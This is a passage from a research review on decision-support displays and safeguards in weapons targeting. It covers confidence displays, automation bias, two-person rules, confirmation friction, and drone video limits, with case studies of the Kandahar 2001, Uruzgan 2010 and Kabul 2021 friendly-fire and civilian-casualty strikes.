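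The format of a confidence display may matter less than designers expect. Bisantz and colleagues (2005), in *Displaying uncertainty*, found few differences in performance between formats, but people did better when a format distinguished more levels of uncertainty. In a second experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 600 people saw the AI's confidence as a needle or a set of dots, and as a single value or a spread, with no measurable difference in accuracy. *Where Are You?* describes research in which people judged fuzziness and graded point size the most intuitive signs of uncertainty on a map. Such ratings are a weaker test than measuring performance, because people can still make bad decisions using a symbol they find intuitive.

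"Unknown" needs more care than the other formats because it can cover several situations. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) separates four problems: the evidence is imprecise, it may belong to a different object, the sources conflict, or the object is of a kind not on the list of possibilities. An operator would respond differently to each. If the evidence is imprecise, the operator has reason to look again with a better sensor. If an IFF reply may belong to another aircraft, as happened on USS Vincennes, a closer look at the reply won't help, and the operator has to check where it came from. A display with enough room could include the reason, as in "unknown: sources conflict".

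### Seconds to decide

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave participants 7 or 10 seconds, while most of these experiments gave people plenty of time. The 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education each identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment described high-confidence advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and low-confidence ones as still being tested and trained.

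The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after high-confidence advice and 4.6% after low-confidence advice. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often after both (11.7% and 11.4%). When the AI was wrong about one of the easier aircraft, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%.

Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, which is a reasonable description of the cadets' attitudes. But the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the confident adviser was no more accurate than the hesitant one. The cadets could not have known this, and they responded sensibly to an unfounded claim. A manufacturer's unsupported claim of "high confidence" could presumably influence a trained crew in the same way.

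*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) reports a target-detection experiment with 41 people. Participants were more willing to follow an aid that displayed high confidence and was described as "expert".

The West Point experiment varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft was visible, so it can't isolate the effect of having less time. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance crews, cites more direct evidence. People who had little time to examine a case before seeing the AI's suggestion relied on it more, while people who had enough time afterwards evaluated it better and followed it less blindly. An air-defence operator with ten seconds has little time either before or after the suggestion. If the label and its confidence appear at the same moment as the track, the operator can't examine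 the track before seeing them.

### Does every number become a threshold?

Critics of confidence displays worry that operators will pick a number, fire at everything above it and stop examining the target. The concern has some basis in practice. Kahn and colleagues discuss Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. According to early reports, operators approved strikes within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect. Citing later reporting, they write that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. If so, the commanders had chosen a threshold before any operator saw a name.

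Using a threshold can be rational. Let *F* be the harm of attacking a friend or civilian and *M* the harm of letting an enemy go. Attacking does less expected harm than holding fire only if the probability that the target is hostile exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If the first error is nine times as bad as the second, the threshold is 90%. A flag on the first road, at 50%, is well below this, while the same flag on the second road is above it. The calculation requires an accurate probability, and it leaves out anything the operator knows that the machine doesn't. It also can't replace the "reasonable certainty" that a positive identification rule may require, but if a console displays percentages, crews may come to treat one of them as the definition of that term.

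A customer service experiment shows that replacing the number with a colour does not remove the threshold. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people chose replies to customers' emails from eight options that an AI had ranked. Half saw a decimal number beside each option, and half saw a traffic light. For two of the ten AI-assisted emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

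| AI's scores for its first and second choices | Traffic lights | Right with numbers | Right with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

In the first email, the designers' cut-off coloured the right answer red, and more people rejected it. In the second, both options were yellow, so people had to choose for themselves, while a third of those shown numbers chose wrongly, perhaps because the AI's first choice was slightly ahead. Two emails are very little evidence, and the groups also differed on a third email where the AI was right, a difference Markus and colleagues can't explain. But the colours clearly depended on cut-offs that the designers had set and users couldn't see. So does a plain box around a vehicle, which appears when the software's score passes a cut-off that someone chose.

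This supports the reply that hiding uncertainty is worse than showing it, as does the finding that pilots stalled more often when they knew only the aid's overall reliability. But the reply depends on the confidence estimate being sound. Marusich and colleagues expect badly calibrated confidence to harm decisions, although they tested only good estimates. The soldiers' results with threat estimates in the 2024 camouflage experiment suggest that even a reasonable estimate doesn't always help.

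The evidence therefore favours showing the machine's confidence where testers have checked it in similar conditions, and otherwise replacing the number with the reason it is missing, such as "not tested in snow". That warning may not stop a crew from firing. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, found that participants shot more friends when friends sometimes had a conspicuous feature that normally marked an enemy. A crew that sees the warning also needs a standing order on what else to check before it fires.

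## Tests of confirmation steps, two-person rules and deliberate delay

A tired crew can forget an order to check again before firing, so designers often build into the controls a step or delay that makes the operator think before acting. This is called deliberate friction. A guarded switch has a cover that the operator has to lift. Separate arm and fire controls require two different actions. In a read-back, whoever receives an order repeats it to the sender. A confirmation screen requires the operator to approve what they have just chosen. A timed delay holds the command for a few seconds, and two-person consent requires a second person to agree.

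Whether these safeguards can prevent a wrong action depends on why the person is about to take it. Someone who makes a slip intends the right action but presses the wrong button. Someone who is mistaken about the target or the machine carries out the action they intended, but the action is wrong. Someone committing an unauthorised act may have no false beliefs.

| Device | Slip | Wrong belief | Unauthorised act |
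|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded switch | Usually stops it | No help | No help |
| Separate arm and fire actions | Usually stop it | No help | No help |
| Read-back | Catches misspoken or misheard words | Helps if the sender compares the words with another source | Little help |
| Confirmation screen | Stops it until "yes" becomes a habit | Helps if the screen shows something new | No help |
| Timed delay | Stops it if the operator can cancel | Helps if the operator uses the time to look again | Little help |
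| Two-person consent | Usually stops it | Helps if the second person has separate evidence | Stops it unless both collude |

Wood (2003), in *Grisly Accidents Call 'Precision Warfare' Into Question*, describes a slip in Bosnia in which an experienced Navy test pilot, whom investigators judged "task-saturated", hit the wrong switch and dropped a 500-pound guided bomb just outside a barracks full of US troops. Requiring a second, different movement to release the bomb might have given him time to notice his error. It would not help a pilot who believed the barracks was the target, because that pilot would make both movements correctly.

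### Two messages and two people

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends separate arm and fire actions for uncrewed weapons. The weapon should fire only after receiving at least two distinct messages in the right order, each from a separate action by whoever controls it. The vehicle carrying the weapon should not be the source of both messages. For example, the guide says smoke grenades on a ground vehicle need several actions to fire, so that bumping a control doesn't set them off. A programme can depart from the guide if it documents its reasons.

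One operator acting on a wrong label can send both messages within a couple of seconds, so two independent messages don't require two independent judgments. The sender can also be software, since the guide's term "control entity" covers both software and humans. Another precept allows software to consent to a release if an operator has set or verified the criteria beforehand. In a different example from the guide, a controller mistakenly asks to fire on friendly forces, and a human commander recognises them and refuses, which comes closer to a check on the controller's beliefs.

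The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two certified people who know the task to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised actions. A person must also enter the signal that indicates intent to use the weapon, because the rules forbid storing that signal in the weapon.

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) treats it as a violation if one person alone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person did nothing. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team. In missile silos, equipment enforces part of the two-person rule. The two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to *Two-man rule* from The President and the Bomb.

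Two-person rules make it very hard for one person to misuse a nuclear weapon. The second person doesn't have to judge whether the target is the right one, so the rules are a poor model for catching a misidentified aircraft. Dual authorisation has a similar purpose in computer security. *NIST SP 800-53*, a US government text published by G5 Cybersecurity, presents it as protection against insiders and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

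A consent rule is weaker when the equipment does not enforce it. On a training range in Kuwait in March 2001, a Navy squadron commander mistook an observation post for the target and bombed it, killing six people. Wood reports that the commander dropped his bombs without the clearance that the rules required from ground controllers. Evidently, nothing in the aircraft prevented this.

### The GPS receiver that changed its answer

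On 5 December 2001, a satellite-guided bomb from a B-52 landed among US special forces and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar. It killed three Americans and injured Hamid Karzai, who was named that day to lead Afghanistan's interim government. The Pentagon first counted five or six Afghan dead, but *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, a Los Angeles Times article, cites local fighters who said about 25 had died.

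Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, reconstructs the error from an unnamed defence official's account. An Air Force controller on the ground had used a GPS receiver to calculate the Taliban position in degrees, minutes and seconds for a Navy jet. The B-52 crew needed decimal degrees, so he did a second calculation and recorded the result. The receiver's battery then died, and when he replaced it, the receiver came back on showing its own position, as it was programmed to do. He mistook this for the target's position and called it in.

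The details of this well-known story are not firmly established. The Los Angeles Times also relied on anonymous officials, and both newspapers reported before the military had finished its inquiry. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* reports that the receiver transmitted the position to the bomber, while according to the newspapers the controller passed it on himself. GAO's *Military Readiness*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists the investigation as complete but doesn't mention the battery. It attributes this and similar accidents in general to human error, departures from procedure, and a lack of experience and training.

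If the account is right, the controller's mistake was a form of mode confusion, and a second click would not have helped, because he would have answered yes to "Send these coordinates?" A read-back has the same weakness. US doctrine for air attacks near friendly troops, *JP 3-09.3*, required a read-back of the target's location and elevation and any restrictions, but a perfect read-back would have repeated the same wrong numbers. The controller could have caught the error only by comparing the numbers with another source, such as his own notes or a map.

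The change of format would have made that comparison harder. Two hypothetical positions two kilometres apart, one due north of the other, might have latitudes of 31.760 and 31.778 in decimal degrees, which look much alike. In the other format, the second latitude is 31° 46′ 41″. A controller in a battle would have to notice that 31.760 and 31° 46′ 41″ refer to different places.

In *Combat fire support*, Harel proposes that the aircraft report its intended impact point and that the troops on the ground verify it. Another string of digits would be just a read-back, but a report of "impact 0 metres from your position" is much harder to miss. Harel also argues that the receiver should never leave its targeting mode by default while someone is using it for targeting.

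The official Loeb quoted saw a training problem and called the error "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations". Training controllers about the battery would help, but MIL-STD-882 ranks design changes first. The receiver could start with an empty target field, or the bomber's equipment could reject a target that matches the caller's position.

Making an attack procedure quicker and easier can also improve decisions if operators get better information. Marine officials told GAO that sending and verifying coordinates took about seven minutes by voice and less than one minute digitally. In Army tests in 2002, ground controllers using digital equipment made the correct attack decision 89% to 93% of the time, against 67% with only their eyes and voice radio. However, a digital link would still have sent the controller's own position to the B-52, and would have sent it sooner.

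### Why two checkers can fail together

Suppose that two people check every target and each misses 10% of errors. The chance that both miss the same error is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where *p* is each person's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the result if they fail independently. The second is the extra risk from failing on the same cases.

| Correlation | Errors that both miss |
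|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If the correlation between two checkers' misses is 0.5, the second checker misses 55% of the errors that the first missed, and if it is 1, the second catches none of them. The correlation is probably well above zero when both people are looking at the same wrong label on the same display.

Checkers may also take less care because they know someone else is checking. If each misses 20% and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, which is more than one careful person working alone would miss.

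Requiring both people to agree also increases wrongful refusals. If each person wrongly refuses to act on 5% of real threats, independently of the other, the pair will refuse to act on nearly 10%.

Real checks can be far less reliable than calculations suggest, as in August 2007, when a B-52 carried nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without anybody involved realising it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, four groups were supposed to check what the missiles carried. If each check independently missed 10% of errors, only one error in 10,000 would get past all four. But people had stopped following the procedures. Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight* reports that the flight crew should have examined every missile, but one person looked only at the six unarmed ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*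 quotes a member of a weapons handling squadron, who told investigators, "All the checks were missed, by many different personnel."

The two-person rule presumably offered little protection during the flight, since the people handling the missiles thought they were harmless. A safeguard that applies only to certain kinds of weapon or target depends on someone having categorized the item correctly.

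A team can fail when its members share a false belief, even if all of them are paying attention. In June 2014, a B-1B bomber killed five US soldiers and one Afghan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the controller was mistaken about the aircraft's targeting capability and that the key members of the team "collectively failed". The bomber's targeting pod couldn't detect the infrared strobes that marked friendly troops, so the absence of strobes in its image was not evidence that no friendly troops were there, regardless of how many people checked it.

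### Crews and nurses

Two experiments in aviation tested whether a second person catches a computer's errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. Training about these errors made participants less likely to follow contradicted instructions, but it did not reduce the number of events they missed.

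Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) then tested professional aircrews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. A second pilot again brought no clear benefit, and neither did training or an on-screen prompt to verify the automated information. Some crews also remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. If a weapon console asks operators to name their evidence, they might likewise sincerely name evidence they hadn't seen.

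Hospitals supply better evidence that a second check can work. Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checking while treating a simulated patient, and planted two errors.

| Planted error | Detected with a single check | Detected with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |

The pairs did even better than the formula predicts for independent checkers, perhaps because a formal procedure makes both people more careful. But the numbers are small and the margins of error are wide. The vial is like a mislabelled switch because anyone who reads it can see the mistake. Catching the wrong dose, however, required a nurse to redo the calculation, and two-thirds of the double-checking group still missed it.

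Evidence from real wards is less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses to children in an Australian hospital. Where the rules required a double check, doing one made no measurable difference to the error rate. The second nurse hardly ever checked independently and usually already knew what the first had found. A review of 13 studies by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found too little evidence to say whether double checking reduces medication errors.

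A weapon crew could make its two-person check independent by having the second person identify the track before seeing the first person's answer. Ideally, the second person would also use a different source, such as a radio call instead of the radar label. Otherwise, both people would still share the radar's mistakes.

### When "yes" becomes a habit

Confirmation screens lose their effect through habituation, in which people respond less to something as they encounter it repeatedly. The best measurements come from studies of computer security warnings. Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at such warnings and found a large drop in visual processing by the second exposure. Vance and colleagues (2018) followed phone users for three weeks as they installed apps. The users heeded permission warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings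 kept changing in appearance.

Requiring people to act can help more than changing how a warning looks. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues repeatedly showed people a dialog box with a field that didn't matter, then put critical information in that field. With designs that briefly blocked the next step to direct attention to the field, people were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as they were with the ordinary box.

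Weapon crews rarely fire in earnest, but they rehearse the launch sequence constantly. In a drill the right answer is nearly always yes, so confirming a launch can become a habit. To prevent this, drills would need to include targets that the crew should refuse at the last step. Varying the warning's appearance seems a doubtful remedy, because an operator under attack has to recognise the warning at once.

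### Making people think before the machine answers

Cognitive forcing designs make people reason about a case before they accept a computer's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them online with people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One required participants to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request. People using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs.

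Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first seems to have made them less willing to accept the AI's advice rather than better at judging when it was right. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. A weapon operator who has already judged a target "hostile" might likewise resist a correct "friendly" label.

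Time pressure also changes the results. Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles with different kinds of AI assistance and found that the most useful kind depended on whether people had to hurry and how readily they tended to over-rely on the AI. A design that works for someone planning a meal may therefore fail for someone tracking a missile. These studies used meal planning, clinical tasks and puzzles, and none tested people under attack.

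### What a delay costs

If getting a second person's approval takes 15 seconds, a crew with 50 seconds to judge a missile has time for it, but a crew with 10 seconds doesn't. The delay hardly matters for an attack on a parked vehicle that nobody expects to move for an hour.

Whether an approval step is worth having depends on the situation, as these invented numbers illustrate. In 100 deliberate strikes, it might prevent two wrong attacks and let one real target escape. It would then be worth having unless losing a real target were more than twice as bad as attacking a wrong one. In defending against a mass missile attack, the same step might prevent one wrong launch and let ten missiles through. It would then be worth having only if a wrong launch were more than ten times as bad as a missile getting through.

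The U.S. Air Force permits deviations from even the nuclear two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security, but it doesn't count war exercises as emergencies. Under the text that G5 Cybersecurity reproduces, organisations should similarly consider the risk of dual authorisation where they need an immediate response. A reliable way to abort after launch would ease the conflict between responding quickly and waiting for a second person's approval.

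Delay can also harm a deliberate strike because the scene may change. During a ten-minute wait for approval, a civilian may walk up to the target vehicle, and the second person may then approve the strike based on outdated information. The Department of Defense guide suggests time-stamping the data used to select a target and considering time limits on the validity of safety-significant commands. If an approval expired after two minutes, someone would have to look again before any later strike.

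### Friction only where it matters

A prompt before every launch soon becomes routine, so a designer might reserve it for doubtful cases. As an invented example, suppose a crew prepares 1,000 launches, 20 of them at wrong targets. If a prompt appears every time and the crew catches 10% of the errors, the crew prevents two wrong launches. Suppose instead that the prompt appears only when sources conflict or data are old, which happens 50 times and covers 12 of the 20 errors. If the crew catches half of those, it prevents six. The universal prompt would do equally well if crews caught 30% of errors with it.

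The other eight errors would reach launch without any prompt, and the crew might take the lack of a prompt as a sign that all was well. Extra steps triggered by uncertainty help only when the software can detect signs of an error. They might have helped on USS Gettysburg if the console had treated failing IFF as one of those signs. They wouldn't have helped the misaligned unit near Tehran, because its own data were consistent.

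The alternative is to put the friction before irreversible actions, regardless of how the software classifies the target. Crews could choose a track or zoom the map without confirmation, but releasing a weapon would require it. So would switching to automatic fire, which commits the crew to launches at targets that haven't appeared yet. Crews often choose the mode before an attack, when a second person has time to think. Designers would have to decide which actions need confirmation by their consequences, not by the names of the controls. In the F/A-18 accident of 2003, for example, the irreversible step was a routine order to ready the launchers.

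Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Buttons Back*, suggest a physical form of selective friction. Their buttons stiffen or retract when the system detects an unsafe action, and the operator may be able to override the resistance by pressing harder. In one example, a button that connects a generator to the power grid becomes easier to press as the two synchronize. A release control could likewise stiffen when a track's identity was in dispute. But the idea exists only as early prototypes, and Goedicke and colleagues haven't established that it works. A frightened operator would probably press hard anyway, so the first test should measure whether people notice the resistance when they are in a hurry.

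## Experiments and strike investigations on remote video and delay

Two people who check a drone strike often watch video from the same camera, so neither can see what the camera misses. On the Predator, an armed US drone, a pilot flew the aircraft and a sensor operator pointed the camera, both from a ground station that could be on another continent. Analysts called screeners watched the same video at another site and typed what they saw into a chat room.

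### Looking through a soda straw

Crews compare the view to looking through a soda straw. At a distance *R*, a camera with a viewing angle θ covers a width of 2*R*·tan(θ/2) on the ground. A 2-degree view from 6 kilometres covers about 210 metres, so a person 150 metres to one side of the target is outside the picture. Widening the view to 10 degrees increases the width to about 1,050 metres but shrinks everything on the screen to a fifth of its size.

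Terwilliger (2012) notes in *Effects of Visual Interaction Methods on Simulated Unmanned Aircraft Operator Situational Awareness* that remote operators also lack peripheral vision, sound and the feeling of motion. A cockpit pilot may notice movement at the edge of vision and turn to look, but a drone crew has to decide where to point the camera before knowing whether anything is there.

How far a crew can widen the view depends on how much detail it needs. In the 1950s John Johnson, who worked for the US Army, measured how much detail observers needed across a target's smallest important dimension, such as a vehicle's height or a person's width. He expressed the results in pairs of light and dark lines. Each pair takes at least two pixels. The last column below applies his results to a person half a metre wide and a hypothetical camera with a picture 640 pixels wide.

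| Task | What the observer can tell | Pixels across the target | Widest usable view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | 2 | 160 m |
| Recognition | Its general class, such as tank or truck | 8 | 40 m |
| Identification | Its type, such as one model of tank | 13 | 25 m |

With these numbers, the observer has only an even chance of success. A 95% chance takes roughly twice as many pixels, which would shrink the last view to about 12 metres. A crew following three vehicles spread along 100 metres of road therefore can't see all of them and study the people in one at the same time.

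Leachtenauer (2003), in *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited*, reviews decades of attempts to predict what people can extract from an image of a given quality. Johnson had used only a few objects. Sanders and Currin (1991), in *Human recognition of infrared images II*, used many more armoured vehicles and asked observers to tell friend from foe as well as one type from another. Extra detail can show whether a tank is friend or foe, because opposing armies often drive different models. It may not do so for people, since a farmer and an insurgent can wear the same clothes and both own a rifle. "Identification" in Johnson's sense falls well short of the positive identification that rules of engagement require.

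### Where delay comes from

Latency is the delay between an event and its appearance on the screen, or between a command and its effect. The drone takes time to compress each picture before sending it, and the ground station takes time to unpack and display it. A relay through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up takes at least 0.24 seconds each way, even at the speed of light. Ground networks and buffering add more delay.

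If the total delay is 1.5 seconds, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second is 22.5 metres from where the screen shows it. If the crew's command takes another half second to reach the drone, the gap grows to 30 metres. A gap of 22.5 metres is about a tenth of the 210-metre view but nearly all of the 25-metre view, so a crew that zooms in for detail also finds it harder to keep a moving vehicle in the picture.

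At a low frame rate, the video misses quick movements between frames and the picture ages before each update. At two frames per second, it ages by up to half a second. A frozen picture is worse, because frozen and live video of a parked car look the same. An on-screen counter showing the picture's age would reveal the difference.

### What experiments have measured

Even short delays make aiming and steering much harder. In MacKenzie and Ware's *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), people pointed at targets on a screen. A lag of 225 milliseconds made their movements take 64% longer and more than tripled their errors. In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied people working a remote arm with delays of a second or more. The operators learned to make a small movement, then stop and wait for the picture to catch up. That works for a parked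 vehicle but not for a moving one, which changes position while the operator waits.

Chen and Thropp (2007) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance*. About 15 frames per second was enough for many control and perception tasks, and performance was often acceptable at 10. Viewers tolerated video at around 5, so a crew may perform worse because of its video without complaining about it.

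The effects on identification are less direct. A steady delay leaves each image intact, so a stationary person is no harder to recognise, though someone else may have walked into the scene since it was captured. Lost frames can remove evidence needed for identification, such as movement. During one mission, a Predator sensor operator said he had only ever been able to see a rifle on infrared video when somebody moved or fired it.

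Designers have tried several remedies. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory surrounded the live video with computer-drawn terrain, which widens the view without shrinking the target as much. Ruff, Lefebvre and colleagues (2007), in *'Picture-in-Picture' Augmentation of UAV Workstation Video Display*, confirmed an earlier finding that this helps people search for landmarks. In a related experiment by Calhoun, Draper and colleagues (2006), participants steered and zoomed a simulated camera to find and mark targets. Symbols drawn over the video reduced their workload and helped them mark points of interest faster. The experiment also varied how often the drone's data refreshed the symbols, since old data can put a symbol in the wrong place. Trinh (1998), in *Investigation of Visual Cueing Aids for UAV Targeting for Real-Time Waypoint Re-Allocation*, tested a simpler aid, a map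 that marks the patch of ground in the camera's view.

These aids help an operator know where the camera is pointing. The computer-drawn terrain comes from stored data, so it can show a ridge outside the camera's view but not a child standing there. Finding a landmark faster is also no evidence that an operator will be better at recognising a civilian.

Predictive displays have a similar limit. In *The Phantom Robot* (1990), Bejczy, Kim and Venema drew a model of a robot arm over delayed video of the real one. The model responded immediately to the operator's commands, showing where the real arm would soon be. This helps with steering because the computer receives the operator's commands and can calculate how the machine will respond. It can't calculate whether another driver is about to turn, so a predicted position for that driver's vehicle is a guess, and the display should mark it as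 one.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. A Predator had been watching the vehicles for more than three and a half hours. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports that up to 23 Afghans were killed and 12 injured. A US special forces commander in the nearby village of Khod had taken them for insurgents trying to surround his men. He was hearing intercepted Taliban radio messages calling fighters together for an attack, but usually couldn't tell where the speakers were.

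The video had serious limits. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), an essay that draws on the investigation's interviews and transcripts, explains that the sensor operator kept the camera mainly on the leading pickup, whose passengers were all male. The women and children were in the other two vehicles, which were partly or wholly out of frame. When the vehicles stopped, the operator zoomed out to show all three, which made the people look smaller. For much of the night, infrared showed them only as hot and cold shapes. Compression further degraded the video sent to other sites, where it sometimes froze.

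The soldiers at Khod saw no video because they had chosen not to bring the laptop that could receive it, and the Predator crew didn't know this. The commander depended on what the crew told his air controller by radio, so he received the crew's interpretation along with its observations. The pilot repeatedly reported "tactical movement", a phrase that mattered under the rules of engagement, when the video showed people getting in and out of vehicles.

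Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes how a crew handled screeners' reports that weighed against a strike. At 5.36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child, and soon afterwards two. The crew argued with them, and the pilot told the controller about two "possible" children. About two hours later the crew was calling them early teenagers, and the screeners then revised their count to one adolescent. At 7.10 the lead screener wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the soldiers to be outflanking them. The crew never passed this assessment on.

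The crew also interpreted a lack of evidence as a sign of hostility. When it saw no rifles, the pilot suggested that the men were hiding them in their clothes. When the passengers stopped to pray, the sensor operator took this as a sign that they were Taliban. According to the investigation, observers positively identified only three weapons in the whole period, in a country where many civilians own weapons.

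Officers at two command posts watched the same video and drew opposite conclusions. At Bagram, a colonel believed that the vehicles were closing in on Khod and pressed for an attack. The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres away when the surveillance began and about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters struck. An icon in the corner of the video showed their direction of travel, but he missed it, and he never looked at a map. Officers at Kandahar, who had screens beside the video showing the route on a map, saw that the vehicles were moving away. A military lawyer there found no sign of a hostile act or hostile intent. The officers agreed to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles, but the commander at Khod didn't know this when he cleared the attack.

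### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, including seven children.

In the Kabul strike, the crews had plenty of video. U.S. Central Command (2021) describes as many as six Reaper drones over a compound linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch, and eight hours spent following a white Corolla that had stopped there. Intelligence reports had warned that attackers would use a white Corolla, and the strike team interpreted each later event to match that warning. It assumed that containers the driver, Ahmadi, loaded into the car held explosives, but they appear to have held water. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of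 the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that the team did not recognise one of his stops as his employer's office.

Just before the launch, the team reported two men at the car and nobody else. A later review of the footage found a few partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, quotes an official inquiry's finding that "trees and courtyard overhang limited visibility angles".

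Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found evidence of a child in the video from two minutes before the launch. *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (Lambert, 2021) quotes him as saying that it was "100% not obvious" and that "You have to be looking for it." According to CBS News, nobody noticed the child at the time. Said later told the New York Times that the video showed two children and four adults nine seconds before launch, according to Just Security. Just Security also cites press reports that CIA analysts elsewhere had seen signs of children, but that their warning did not reach the strike team in time.

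The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of Said's classified report, attributes the civilian casualties to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

### Would better video have prevented the strikes?

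| | Uruzgan | Kabul |
|---|---|---|
| What the picture hid or blurred | Women and children in the second and third vehicles | People under trees and an overhang; the contents of the containers |
| What people read into it | Military manoeuvres, hidden rifles | Explosives, accomplices |
| What didn't reach the person deciding | The screeners' view that the vehicles were leaving; the plan to stop and search them | The reported CIA warning; the nature of the aid office |

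The table omits delay because it probably mattered little in these strikes. The Uruzgan vehicles rarely exceeded 10 miles per hour, and the Corolla was parked.

The best argument for better video is the failure to identify the women in Uruzgan. One of them recalled that men and women got out together to pray, at a time when the Predator was watching. About an hour later, the pilot relayed the screeners' assessment of 21 men, two possible children and no females. A sharper picture, or a second drone watching the other vehicles, might well have shown the women, and the crew would have found their presence much harder to explain away than the absence of rifles.

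Airwars describes another mistake from Ramadi, Iraq, where a 2015 strike killed a child whom the targeting team had first perceived as "an unknown heavy object". Reviewers could see the mistake when they watched the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television. This suggests that some errors come from the screen rather than the camera. But the reviewers were responding to an allegation of civilian harm, so they were also looking for a person in a way the original team was not.

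More of the evidence points to expectation and communication. In Uruzgan, the lawyer and the screeners saw problems in the same poor video that convinced the crew. Better video would have shown more clearly that the men's hands were empty, but the crew already took empty hands to mean hidden weapons. The official investigation blamed inaccurate reporting by the crew and poor analysis by the command posts. It also found that the crew ignored or played down information that the vehicles were anything other than an attacking force.

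A sharper picture can also make little difference when the observer doesn't know what is normal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team in Kabul gives a car a 20% chance of carrying a bomb and then sees the driver load heavy containers, as 90% of bombers would. If the team thinks that only 5% of innocent drivers would do the same, the probability rises to 82%. If it knows about the city's water shortages and puts that figure at 60%, the probability rises only to 27%. The video is identical in both cases, and a sharper one still wouldn't show what was inside the containers.

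The Kabul strike combined two mistakes that need different remedies. Better video would probably not have cleared Ahmadi, since the team saw what he was doing and misunderstood it. It might have revealed the children, but only if someone was looking for them. Said's recommendations included a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike, and Just Security reports that he proposed red-teaming, in which someone is assigned to argue against the team's conclusion.

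Both investigations have the usual weakness of hindsight. Said spent weeks studying data that the team had to interpret in hours. Like the air-defence inquiries, neither includes a count of the times that crews held fire. None of the experiments described here separated the two explanations. A new experiment could do so by showing observers the same scenes in sharp or degraded video, after telling half of each group to expect an attack.

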